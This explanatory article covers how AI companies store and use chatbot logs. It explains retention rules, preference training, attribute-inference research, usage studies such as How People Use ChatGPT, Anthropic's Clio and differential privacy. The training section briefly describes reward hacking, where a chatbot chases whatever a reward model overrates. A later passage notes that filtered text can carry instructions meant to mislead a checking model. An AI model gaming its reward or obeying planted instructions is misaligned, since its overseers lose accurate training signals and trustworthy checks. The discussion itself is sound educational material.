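# What AI developers learn about users from chat logs, and how that knowledge is used and misused

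## Chat logs and how language models learn from feedback

A chatbot is a program that replies to typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text to predict how a passage continues. The models run on the companies' servers, so every message is sent to the company, which usually keeps a copy for some time. An interaction log is the stored record of a chat: the messages, the replies, any ratings, the times and the account details.

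About half of American adults say they have used an AI tool, according to a June 2026 Pew Research Center study cited in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026). Developers use the resulting chat logs to improve their models and catch misuse. The logs also contain much of the information someone would need to influence the user.

### From message to stored record

Suppose a tenant types into a chatbot app, "My landlord is keeping my deposit. Write him a firm letter." The app sends the message to the company's servers with an account identifier and some technical details about the phone. Software there combines it with earlier messages in the chat, the company's standing instructions for the model and, if the user has switched on a memory feature, notes from previous chats. Automatic filters called classifiers may check the text for prohibited content. The model produces its reply one token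 (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The tenant finds the letter too soft, asks for another version, copies it and presses the thumbs-up button. Two days later, the tenant returns to the app with the landlord's answer.

By then the company may have stored four layers of information. The most obvious is what the user and the model wrote, along with anything the user uploaded. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* counts prompts, files, images, audio, video and data from connected services as user content.

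Developers also collect data about the text, often called metadata. OpenAI collects the user's internet address and browser type, the date and time of each request, the device's name and identifiers, and a general location inferred from the internet address. The user's account also contains a name, contact details, a date of birth and a payment history.

The request for a second letter, the thumbs-up and the return two days later are behaviour, a separate layer of the record. The thumbs-up is explicit feedback, a judgement the user gives on purpose. Asking again, correcting the model or leaving is implicit feedback, which the company has to interpret and can get wrong. A person who closes the app after one reply may have got what they needed or may have given up. Companies also track engagement, which is how many people use a product, how often and how much. One measure of engagement is retention,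 which is whether a user is still active after a set period. Some of this behavioural data is kept longer than the chats. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google deletes a user's chats after 18 months by default, but keeps information about how often a person uses Gemini until that person deletes their whole Google account.

The last layer is what the company infers from the other three. The deposit letter suggests a renter in a dispute, perhaps short of money. OpenAI uses personal data to estimate users' ages so that it can give younger ones a suitable version of the product, though it also states that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people. This layer also includes a classifier's score for how likely a message is to break the rules. Anthropic may keep the text of a chat flagged by its safety systems for up to two years and the scores for up to seven,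 according to *How long do you store my data?* The company can therefore still hold a score five years after deleting the text needed to check it.

### Consumer, business and developer accounts

How long an AI developer keeps chat logs, and whether it trains models on them, depends heavily on the type of account. A consumer account belongs to an individual. A business account belongs to an organisation, which provides the chatbot to its staff. A developer account gives access through an API (application programming interface), which lets the customer's own software send text to the model and receive replies. A person using an airline's help desk may be talking to a model through an API without knowing whose model it is.

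Anthropic applies the same training terms to free and paid personal accounts, and Google seems to do the same. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave users of its free, Pro and Max plans a choice about training, under terms that exclude business, government, education and API use. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), from the volunteer community anoni.net, reports that Google's help pages, checked on 8 November 2026, did not distinguish between paid and free plans in the passages on training. It infers that the same rules cover both, though Google has not stated this.

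For organisations, the default is the opposite. OpenAI promises in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* not to train on its business customers' inputs or outputs unless they opt in. Anthropic makes a similar promise in *Is my data used for model training?*, and Google does so for qualifying editions of Workspace, its office software. The rules for ordinary chats in late 2026 are as follows.

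| Account | Training by default | Storage of ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Yes, with an opt-out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Gemini, personal, age 18 or over | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | 18 months, adjustable; 72 hours with the setting off |
| Claude, personal | If the user allows it | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years in de-identified form if the user allows training |
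| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu | No | Qualifying organisations set the period |
| Gemini in qualifying Workspace editions | No | The organisation's administrator controls the settings |
| Claude for Work | No | Until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API | No | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs; longer for some features |
| Claude API | No | Up to 30 days |

A work account protects an employee's chats from being used in training, but the employee loses some privacy at work. Administrators of a ChatGPT business account can read its content, and Google warns people with work or school accounts that they may not be able to see how long their chats are kept.

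Sending feedback can move a chat from the most protected column of the table to the least protected. When a Claude user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for five years and may train on it, even if it comes from a business account. When a Gemini user who has turned off activity storage sends feedback, Google receives the last 24 hours of their chats along with it. Anthropic may also use consumer chats flagged for safety to train the models its safety team uses, even if the user has opted out of training in general.

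At the other extreme, some organisations arrange for the AI company to keep almost nothing, which the companies call zero data retention. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it does not keep prompts or replies once it has processed a request. There are small exceptions. If a classifier detects a possible image of child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, and a technique that speeds up repeated requests may leave encrypted intermediate calculations on its machines for up to 24 hours.

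Anthropic has gone further and withdrawn the arrangement by default for its strongest models. It argues in *Covered Models* that some misuse can be detected only across many requests, so a safety system needs stored history. Prompts and replies for these models, which include the widely available Claude Fable 5.2, are stored for at least 30 days, although eligible customers can get a temporary exemption. In November 2026, the company opened a public beta of a compromise. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys, and only automated monitoring on the provider's side can read them. OpenAI previewed a comparable system in August. Both systems still need stored logs to detect patterns across requests.

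### From comparisons of replies to a trained chatbot

Developers train a model on chats late in its development. The first stage, pretraining, has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) after each error. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. It may follow a question with three more questions, because many documents contain lists of questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good replies, often written by people.

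Training a language model on example replies has limits. It is hard to write the ideal letter to a landlord and harder still to define one in a formula, but most people can look at two letters and say which is better. So the developer collects comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two replies, and a person's choice between them. With enough comparisons, the developer can train a reward model, a separate model that takes in a prompt and a reply and produces a single number predicting how good people will judge the reply to be.

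Comparisons contain no numbers, only choices, and the bridge between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let *a* be the score of reply A and *b* the score of reply B. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the firm letter a score of 2 and the soft letter a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the function gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), which is about 1 / 1.37, or 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts that a person will choose the firm letter 73% of the time. If the person chooses it, training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the person chooses the soft letter, training pushes the scores closer together,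 nearly three times as strongly (0.73 against 0.27), because the prediction was further off.

The formula uses only the gap between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as any other one-point gap, so a score measures whether one reply beats another, not whether it is good in itself. The formula also gives each reply a single score for all users. If 73 people in 100 prefer firm letters and 27 prefer soft ones, the reward model learns a one-point advantage for firmness and treats the minority's preference as noise, unless something in the prompt shows which kind of person is asking.

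Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, comes next. The chatbot writes replies to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. No person needs to read these replies, which makes the method affordable at scale but leaves it dependent on the reward model. That model was trained on a limited set of comparisons and is reliable only for text that resembles them. A chatbot trained hard to raise its score will drift towards whatever the reward model overrates, which might be length, confident phrasing or gibberish. Scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage is called reward hacking.

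To limit the drift, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

total = score − β × ln(new probability of the reply / original probability of the reply)

The average of this logarithm over many replies is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The number β (beta) sets the size of the penalty for that distance. When β is 0.5, a reply that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses about 1.15 points, which outweighs a one-point advantage in score. If training reaches the best possible total, a one-point advantage multiplies a reply's odds against its rival by e^(1/β), which is about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A small β can therefore turn a mild preference in the data into a strong one in the chatbot.

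The penalty limits how far the model moves but doesn't affect whether it moves in a good direction. If the people making the comparisons slightly favour long letters, the chatbot will write longer letters, in normal prose that incurs little penalty.

Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the chatbot itself and needs no separate reward model. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace human judgement with an automatic check, such as running the code. No such check exists for a letter to a landlord, so the result depends on who does the judging.

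### Paid annotators and ordinary users

In the classic version of this method, the developer pays people called annotators to compare or rate replies. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. Annotators follow written guidelines on what to reward and how to weigh qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy against each other. The developer chooses what they see, can measure how often annotators agree with one another, and can rewrite the guidelines if the results are poor. Some annotators work on real chats. Google, for example, has reviewers assess whether Gemini's replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which it then uses to train its models.

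Users rate replies without guidelines, so the tenant's thumbs-up could mean that the letter was legally sound, that it sounded suitably angry, or that it arrived quickly. Users also choose when to rate, so the ratings come only from people who felt moved to press a button. And users usually see a single reply, while the Bradley-Terry formula requires a comparison between two. A regenerated reply comes closer to providing that comparison, because the user has seen two answers to the same request.

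Users know things that annotators don't. The tenant knows what the letter was for and will eventually learn whether the landlord paid, while an annotator reading the same chat has to guess at both. But the thumbs-up usually comes within seconds, before the tenant has sent the letter, so it records only how good the reply looked. Outsiders can seldom tell how much weight a company gives to ratings from users or from annotators. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told ABC News that there is very little transparency about what companies do with chats once they use them for training, including what they remove beforehand.

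Besides training models, developers can use chat logs for detection and persuasion. Classifiers and investigators search chats for fraud, cyberattacks and users in danger. A system with a record of what a person worries about and which replies they liked can also tailor arguments, recommendations or advertisements to them. Company policies already differ on advertising. OpenAI personalises the advertisements on its Free and Go plans, subject to the user's settings, while Google states that it does not use Gemini chats to show advertisements and will tell users if that changes.

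## What chats reveal about a person and about a population

Suppose a woman, without naming an illness, types into a chatbot, "I have a 13-hour flight on Friday. How do I keep my pens cool, will the sensor on my arm set off the scanner, and how many carbs are in a chicken meal?"

The developer can learn three kinds of things from this chat. Stated knowledge is what the woman wrote, namely that she is flying on Friday, carries pens that must stay cool, wears a sensor and counts carbohydrates. Inferred knowledge is a conclusion about her that she did not write. Her questions together suggest that she has diabetes and injects insulin. Group-level knowledge is about users as a whole and does not depend on her using the app, for example that questions about flying with medicine rise every July.

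Stated facts, inferences and patterns among users can all be wrong. The user may have pasted in a message from her sister, in which case the stated facts are about someone else. Even if everything she wrote is true, the inference that she has diabetes may be false, because some weight-loss drugs also come in pens that need to stay cool, and some people without diabetes wear a glucose sensor to watch their diet. A pattern among users may come from a poor sample.

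A company can also use what it knows about a group to guess something about one person. Suppose that 90 of every 100 users who mention keeping pens cool, an arm sensor and carbohydrates say in another chat that they have diabetes. Software that applies this pattern to the traveller will estimate a 90% chance that she has diabetes. If it treats every such traveller as having diabetes, it will be wrong about 10 in every 100. Deleting her chat removes her statements from the company's records, but the company can still apply the pattern to the next traveller with the same accuracy.

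### Inferring traits from text

Researchers call this kind of guessing attribute inference. Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich drew wide attention to it in 2023, when they gave Reddit users' comments to language models and asked for the writers' age, location, income and other traits. Earlier methods usually needed a separate classifier for each trait, trained on labelled examples, while a general-purpose language model needs only an instruction. Later researchers have reused the team's template. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), the attacker places a person's text between an opening and a closing instruction, the model guesses each trait, and the score is the number of correct guesses.

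*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) includes an example of a short text that states neither the writer's city nor their age. The writer complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, a crowded mall before Maghrib (the Muslim sunset prayer) and the price of karak, a spiced milky tea. The writer remembers coming home from school in 2010 and watching the opening of the Asian Games. The vocabulary points to the Gulf, and Industrial Area is a well-known district of Doha. Someone who was 12 to 17 in 2010 is 28 to 33 in 2026, the age range given in the paper. Each clue is weak alone, since many cities have an industrial area and many people drink karak.

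*Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) asks a model to read one ChatGPT prompt and guess eight things about its writer, including occupation, place of birth, relationship status and income. *GraphProfiler* (2026) gives stricter instructions. The model must answer "Unknown" if the text does not support a conclusion, rate its confidence from 1 to 5, and explain which clues it used. It may use indirect clues if they are concrete, but may not guess from stereotypes. The ban on stereotypes is meant to keep knowledge about groups out of claims about one person, but the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, "Industrial Area" suggests Doha only because the model has learned how people in Doha write.

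Accuracy figures for such tests mean little without a baseline. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) tested whether Google's Gemini could infer people's traits from the online advertisements they were shown. Gemini picked the right age bracket 41% of the time, compared with 21% for always guessing the most common bracket in the Australian census, and its average error was less than one bracket. For employment, however, always guessing "full-time" was right 57% of the time, so a model could reach that score without learning anything about individuals. Both Gemini and human judges had difficulty inferring income. A chat in which people explain their own problems probably reveals more than the advertisements they see. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that fairly simple machine-learning models could infer sensitive traits from Reddit comments without the broad knowledge of a large language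 model.

Removing names and addresses does little to prevent this. Browser extensions can highlight personal details before a user sends a message, but *Beyond PII* (2025) found them much weaker against implicit clues, such as a landmark that reveals a city. The traveller's message contains no name to remove, and an extension would have to delete the pens, the sensor and the carbohydrates, which the question can't be answered without.

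These experiments measure what a model can infer. They often use Reddit comments or invented profiles because the researchers need to know the right answers. They don't show which inferences a developer makes about its own users. A developer that chose to make such inferences would have months of chats and the account details to work from.

### *How People Use ChatGPT*

The best-known study of users as a group is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming. It tracks ChatGPT's use from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults used it. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the sample size as 1.5 million conversations, but *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, so OpenAI's figure probably refers to messages.

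A language model read each message, along with a written instruction and up to ten earlier messages from the same chat, and chose a label from a fixed list. One instruction was to judge whether the message was likely to be part of someone's job, with "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. Others were to pick one of 24 topics, or to decide whether the user was asking for information, requesting a task or expressing something. Deming explained in his newsletter, forklightning, that the ten-message window was a compromise, because a single message often lacks context but some people keep one long chat that jumps between subjects. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a study of 2,626 American users of ChatGPT and Gemini, dealt with the same problem by splitting long histories into about 395,000 shorter conversations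 according to whether consecutive prompts shared words.

The researchers had ruled out reading users' messages, so they tested the model's labelling instructions on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. People labelled some of these chats by hand, and the team compared their labels with the model's. The version of WildChat used in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) holds about 1.04 million transcripts from April 2023 to May 2024.

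Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical review, objects that this check covered only 149 conversations and that the human labellers often disagreed with one another. On topics, their agreement had a kappa of 0.46. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when labellers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If two labellers would pick the same topic 10% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.46 means they agreed about 51% of the time.

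A huge sample does not solve this problem. With 1.58 million randomly chosen messages, the margin of sampling error for a topic with a 2% share is only about 0.02 percentage points. But if the model tends to label worries about a marriage as practical advice, the share for relationships will be too low however many messages it processes. Labelling models can also favour certain ratings. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 249,834 Claude conversations that used Anthropic's analysis tool Clio, changed some of its rating scales from five points to six because the model tended to choose the middle value. Trends are more reliable than levels because the model follows the same instructions throughout, provided its errors stay roughly constant.

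The researchers studied occupation and education through a data clean room, a closed system in which they could run approved queries without seeing any individual's record. *How People Use ChatGPT* reports no results for groups of fewer than 100 users. In Deming's table of occupations and work activities, an X marks each cell that fell below the limit. The rule makes it harder to single people out but also removes small groups from the findings.

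### What the study found

Three broad topics accounted for nearly 80% of messages: practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and seeking information (21.3%). Tutoring and teaching, a category within practical guidance, made up 10.2% of all messages. In about two thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, critique or translate text they supplied. Computer programming made up 4.2% of all messages.

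Relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages. Deming contrasts this with a *Harvard Business Review* article that ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, based on posts in online forums. People post about experiences they find remarkable, so forums are a poor guide to how common a use is. Still, the United Nations University's summary *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts the daily total at over 2.5 billion, which implies more than 47 million such messages a day.

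Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages grew 3.4-fold over that year, while other messages grew eightfold. More than two thirds of the growth in personal use came from changes within groups of people who had joined at the same time, rather than mainly from new users with different interests. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, requested a task in 40% and expressed something in the other 11%.

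The researchers estimated gender from first names. Among users whose names could be classified, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by July 2025. Harvard (2025) reports that adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages, and Deming called the scale of young people's use surprising. The study left out minors and people who used ChatGPT without logging in. It also left out business and education accounts, so it understates use at work.

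### Newer usage studies

OpenAI now publishes similar figures regularly under the name Signals. The October 2026 release covers a million messages a month over 27 months, labelled with the same instructions as in the 2025 study. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through the release's 24 spreadsheets and found large changes.

| Share of sampled messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
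|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| From users with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |

The sample excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so some of the fall in programming may come from programmers moving to Codex or a competitor. It also excludes anyone who has deleted their account or opted out of training. People who opt out may well have more sensitive chats, but readers can't check this from the published figures.

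Outside researchers can't reanalyse a company's totals, so some ask users to donate their own chat histories. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a website for small paid tasks. The participants downloaded their complete ChatGPT histories. A program on their own computers removed names and contact details before they uploaded 202,590 conversations, along with their age and gender.

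The researchers sorted the chats into OpenAI's categories and also had software group them by similarity. The similarity groups revealed uses that are hidden within OpenAI's broad categories, such as translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, and self-reflection in Brazil. Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in every country. The share in which people mainly expressed themselves grew over three years from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more. That is well above OpenAI's 11%, but OpenAI counted messages and this study counted whole conversations. Its participants were also unusual because two thirds were men, and all did paid tasks online and were willing to share their chat history for money.

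In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) also found that self-expression was growing, based on 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella caution that WildChat leans towards technical users, who chose to reach ChatGPT through an unusual website.

The largest donated collection is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which covers 3.4 million conversations by 65,689 American adults from July 2025 to June 2026. Its results on health vary widely with what researchers measure. Health and medicine was the main subject of 10% of conversations, more than any other subject. A classifier that checked every conversation for health content, including emotional support, found it in 22%. Of the people in the collection, 49% had at least one conversation in which health was the main or a secondary subject. A company deciding how carefully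 to handle medical information would get a very different impression from the 10% figure than from the 49% figure.

Emotional support accounted for 20% of the broader health category, or about 4% of all conversations. OpenAI's figure of 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection covers a narrower category and is based on earlier messages, so the difference does not show that emotional use has doubled.

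### Emotional use and well-being

Usage shares also don't show whether emotional chats help or harm people. OpenAI and MIT studied that question in several ways. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for emotional cues, and surveyed over 4,000 users about how they saw ChatGPT. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues. An average across all users would hide this group, for whom the effects are likely to matter most.

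The two organisations also ran a 28-day trial with 981 people. They randomly assigned participants to different versions of ChatGPT, which varied, for example, in whether they communicated by text or by voice. Random assignment should have made the groups similar at the start, so a difference between them at the end can be attributed to the version they used. The effect of voice was mixed and depended on people's emotional state at the start and on how long they used the chatbot.

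People who used ChatGPT more during the month tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot at the end of it. Random assignment does not help explain this link, because participants chose how much to chat. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, perhaps by taking time from friends, or loneliness may have led them to chat more. Something else, such as losing a job, may instead have caused both.

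Measuring loneliness at the start of the trial rules out some explanations but not all. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably chat more from then on and be lonelier by the fourth, even if the chatbot had no effect. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, for instance by giving half of the participants a daily limit. The results for voice have the same problem when the analysis compares light and heavy users, because those participants also chose how much to chat.

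### What chat logs leave out

A chat log doesn't show what happens after the user stops typing. If the traveller gets advice about her pens and leaves, the log doesn't show whether she followed it or whether the insulin stayed cold. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment in health care, 81.5% of patients' conversations with a chatbot consisted of one message and one reply. The researchers could link the chats to 956 clinic visits, but an ordinary chatbot company usually has only the chats.

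Even a user's satisfaction is hard to judge from the text. Human labellers who rated the quality of interactions to validate the 2025 ChatGPT study agreed barely more often than chance would predict (kappa = 0.13), according to the *Thoughtful Technologist* review. If people who read the whole exchange can't agree on whether it went well, a classifier has no reliable standard to learn from.

It is also hard to interpret what is missing from a chat log. In the Rutgers University data, users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of conversations about politics and cited an outside source in 0.36%. These figures are a minimum for how often users check what ChatGPT says about politics, because a user who opens a newspaper's website in another tab leaves no trace in the chat.

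Logs also don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT provides economic value by helping people make decisions. Their data show that people often ask for such help and, as far as a classifier can tell, like the answers. Finding out whether the decisions improved would require a comparison with similar people who decided without ChatGPT. The traveller might otherwise have phoned a pharmacist and received the same or better advice, or she might have packed the pens in her suitcase and ruined them. The value of the chatbot's answer depends on which of these would have happened, and the log would be the same in each case.

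Finally, people who don't use a product leave no logs. In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2023 and early 2024, including workers who didn't use ChatGPT. They linked the answers to official records of the workers' education, earnings and wealth. Many workers saw a large potential benefit, but their employers' restrictions or the belief that they needed training held them back. OpenAI could not have learned this from its chats, because workers whose employers forbid ChatGPT have no chats where they could mention the restriction.

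## Studying chats without reading them

Suppose a baker writes to Claude, "I own half of Pike Street Bakery in Tollerby. My partner Dev is drinking again and I want to buy him out. What is his half worth?" Anthropic may want to know how many people ask for help buying out a business partner, but it doesn't need to know about Dev. Privacy-preserving analytics methods report patterns across many chats while limiting what anyone learns about one person.

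For the 2025 ChatGPT study, OpenAI's economists had a model choose labels from a fixed list, so they could count only topics that someone had thought of in advance. Anthropic built Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", to find topics that nobody had listed. To do that, Clio has to describe what people talk about, and a written description can include private details more easily than a count can.

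### From one chat to a published topic

Clio, the system described by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), starts with a random sample of chats. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version, reads each chat and answers questions such as what the user asked for and in which language. Each answer is called a facet. Ordinary software can work out some facets, such as the number of messages.

Clio removes identifying details in the same step. Anthropic's instructions limit the description of the request to two sentences and forbid names, locations, phone numbers and all other proper nouns. For the baker, a good description would be "The user wants to value a business partner's share of a small food business in order to buy it." This omits the bakery, the town and Dev. The description should also omit the partner's drinking, which has little to do with the request, but the instructions don't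 clearly forbid mentioning it because "a partner with a drinking problem" contains no name.

Next, an embedding model turns each description into 768 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the descriptions into k groups, or clusters. It starts with k temporary centres, assigns each description to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The baker's description would probably land among others about valuing shares in restaurants, salons and family firms. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because people planning coordinated abuse could use them to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

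Clio then drops every cluster with too few chats or accounts. It counts accounts as well as chats because one person could produce all the chats in a large cluster.

If the baker's cluster is large enough, a more capable model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024) reads 50 randomly chosen descriptions from it, along with 50 similar ones from just outside it to help identify what sets the cluster apart. The model then writes a two-sentence summary and a name of at most ten words, such as "Value a partner's share of a small business", again under instructions to leave out private information.

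Finally, a model rates the privacy of each cluster's name and summary from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the text could identify a person or a handful of people, 3 means it might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, and 5 means it has no identifying details. If the summary mentioned a bakery in Tollerby, the model should give it a 1 or 2, and Clio would remove the cluster.

Claude also arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, so an analyst could start from a broad heading about business and work down to the baker's cluster. The analyst sees the cluster's name, summary and size, but can't open the chats in it. Processing 100,000 chats cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so Anthropic can afford to do this often.

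These protections apply when Anthropic uses Clio for research. Anthropic's safety team has a version without the size thresholds or the audit, because it is meant to find accounts that break the rules. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that staff can link those results to individual accounts, and that only a small number of authorised employees can see them.

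### Accuracy and privacy tests

To measure Clio's accuracy on chats with known topics, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 chats in 15 languages, spread over 20 categories. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language. On 19,488 chats about harmful subjects, such as drug manufacturing, its accuracy fell to 84%. The team attributes part of the drop to Claude's tendency to avoid writing realistic harmful chats, and part to overlap between the categories. Claude both wrote and sorted the test chats, so real chats may well be harder to sort.

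The team also checked some real chats by hand. Clio's descriptions were accurate for 96% of 200 chats. Most errors came from long chats that covered several subjects, some of which the model left out. On average, about 3% of the chats in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

To check privacy, the team ran the auditor on 5,000 sampled chats at three stages. About 10% of the raw chats contained private information (a score of 1 or 2), compared with about 1.5% of Clio's descriptions of them. None of the final cluster summaries scored 3 or below. The team also tested the auditor on 1,237 summaries, about half of which contained invented private details, and it was right 98% of the time.

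These results depend on the auditor's standard for privacy, which is whether details would identify someone to a stranger. One example in its instructions describes a user's severe suicidal thoughts and gets a 5 because nothing in it points to a particular person. By the same standard, a summary about a bakery owner whose partner drinks could also score well, because a stranger couldn't connect it to Dev, though his neighbours might.

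### What has changed since 2024

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside groups design studies with it. Researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 chats from April and May 2026. They wrote the questions, Claude answered them for every chat, and the researchers received only clusters and counts. Anthropic could check their write-ups for accuracy and for private, confidential or dangerous information, but had no other say in the findings.

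Mistakes are hard to catch in data that nobody can read, so the researchers tested their questions on the public WildChat collection, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. Some questions that worked on WildChat still produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users' chats. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that the company withheld one set of Oxford's results because it suspected that a badly worded question had distorted them. It also gives an invented example in which Claude is asked for each user's attitude to running. Claude will find one in every chat, and may decide that a person who wants book recommendations dislikes running because reading is done sitting down. Researchers can reduce such errors by allowing "not applicable" as an answer.

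Another warning in the appendix is that the 2024 accuracy figures cover only the topic of a chat. They don't cover how Claude behaved or how the user felt, which is what the Oxford group studied. The group's early results suggest that people were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when Claude refused or disagreed. Both links are plausible, but Claude judged both sides of each chat, so a tendency to describe friendly exchanges in cheerful terms could by itself produce the link between warmth and positivity.

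Descriptions of harm should be read with similar caution. Anthropic's prompts slightly favour cluster names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps staff spot abuse but makes ordinary chats look worse. For example, legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters only to see what it consists of.

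Before releasing the results, Anthropic's staff read every cluster description. They altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, including some that described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. The company also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the clusters. The team identified nobody, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to change how Claude writes the descriptions.

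### Four kinds of protection

Companies often call data "anonymised" or "aggregated" without saying which protections they applied. Removing names, setting a minimum group size, filtering with a model and adding differential privacy each protect against different risks.

Removing names and contact details stops a reader from searching for them, but leaves the clues used in attribute inference. In the baker's message, it would remove "Dev" but leave the drinking and the half-owned bakery.

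A minimum group size makes it harder to single out any one person. The formal version, k-anonymity, requires every published record to look the same as at least k − 1 others. Group size doesn't protect people if everyone in the group has the same secret. If a cluster contains 50 people, all with business partners who drink, anyone who knows the baker is in it learns that the baker's partner, Dev, drinks. Readers can also recover a hidden number by subtraction. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, a study sorts 100 chats by user frustration and reports 70% as low and 29% as medium. The system hides the "high" category because it is too small, but a reader can work out that it contains one chat.

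Model-based filtering uses a language model to judge whether a text reveals too much about someone. It can catch identifying details such as "the only bakery in a fishing village", which a search for names would miss. But the results depend on the wording of the prompt and the version of the model, and the text being checked may contain instructions meant to mislead the model.

Differential privacy limits how much any one chat can change the published result. The limit holds whatever the chat contains and whatever the reader already knows, so nobody has to decide which details are sensitive. The method makes the results less accurate because it adds random error to them.

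### How differential privacy works

Take two collections of chats, x and x′, that are identical except that one of them includes the baker's chat and the other doesn't. Let M be an analysis that involves some randomness, and let E be any set of results it might publish. The analysis is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of collections and every E,

P(M(x) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) is in E) + δ

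The rule must also hold with x and x′ swapped, so including the baker's chat can't make a result much more or less likely. Epsilon (ε) sets the largest factor by which the probability may change, e^ε, which is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and 2.72 at ε = 1. Delta (δ) is a small allowance, such as 1 in 100,000, for outcomes that break this limit.

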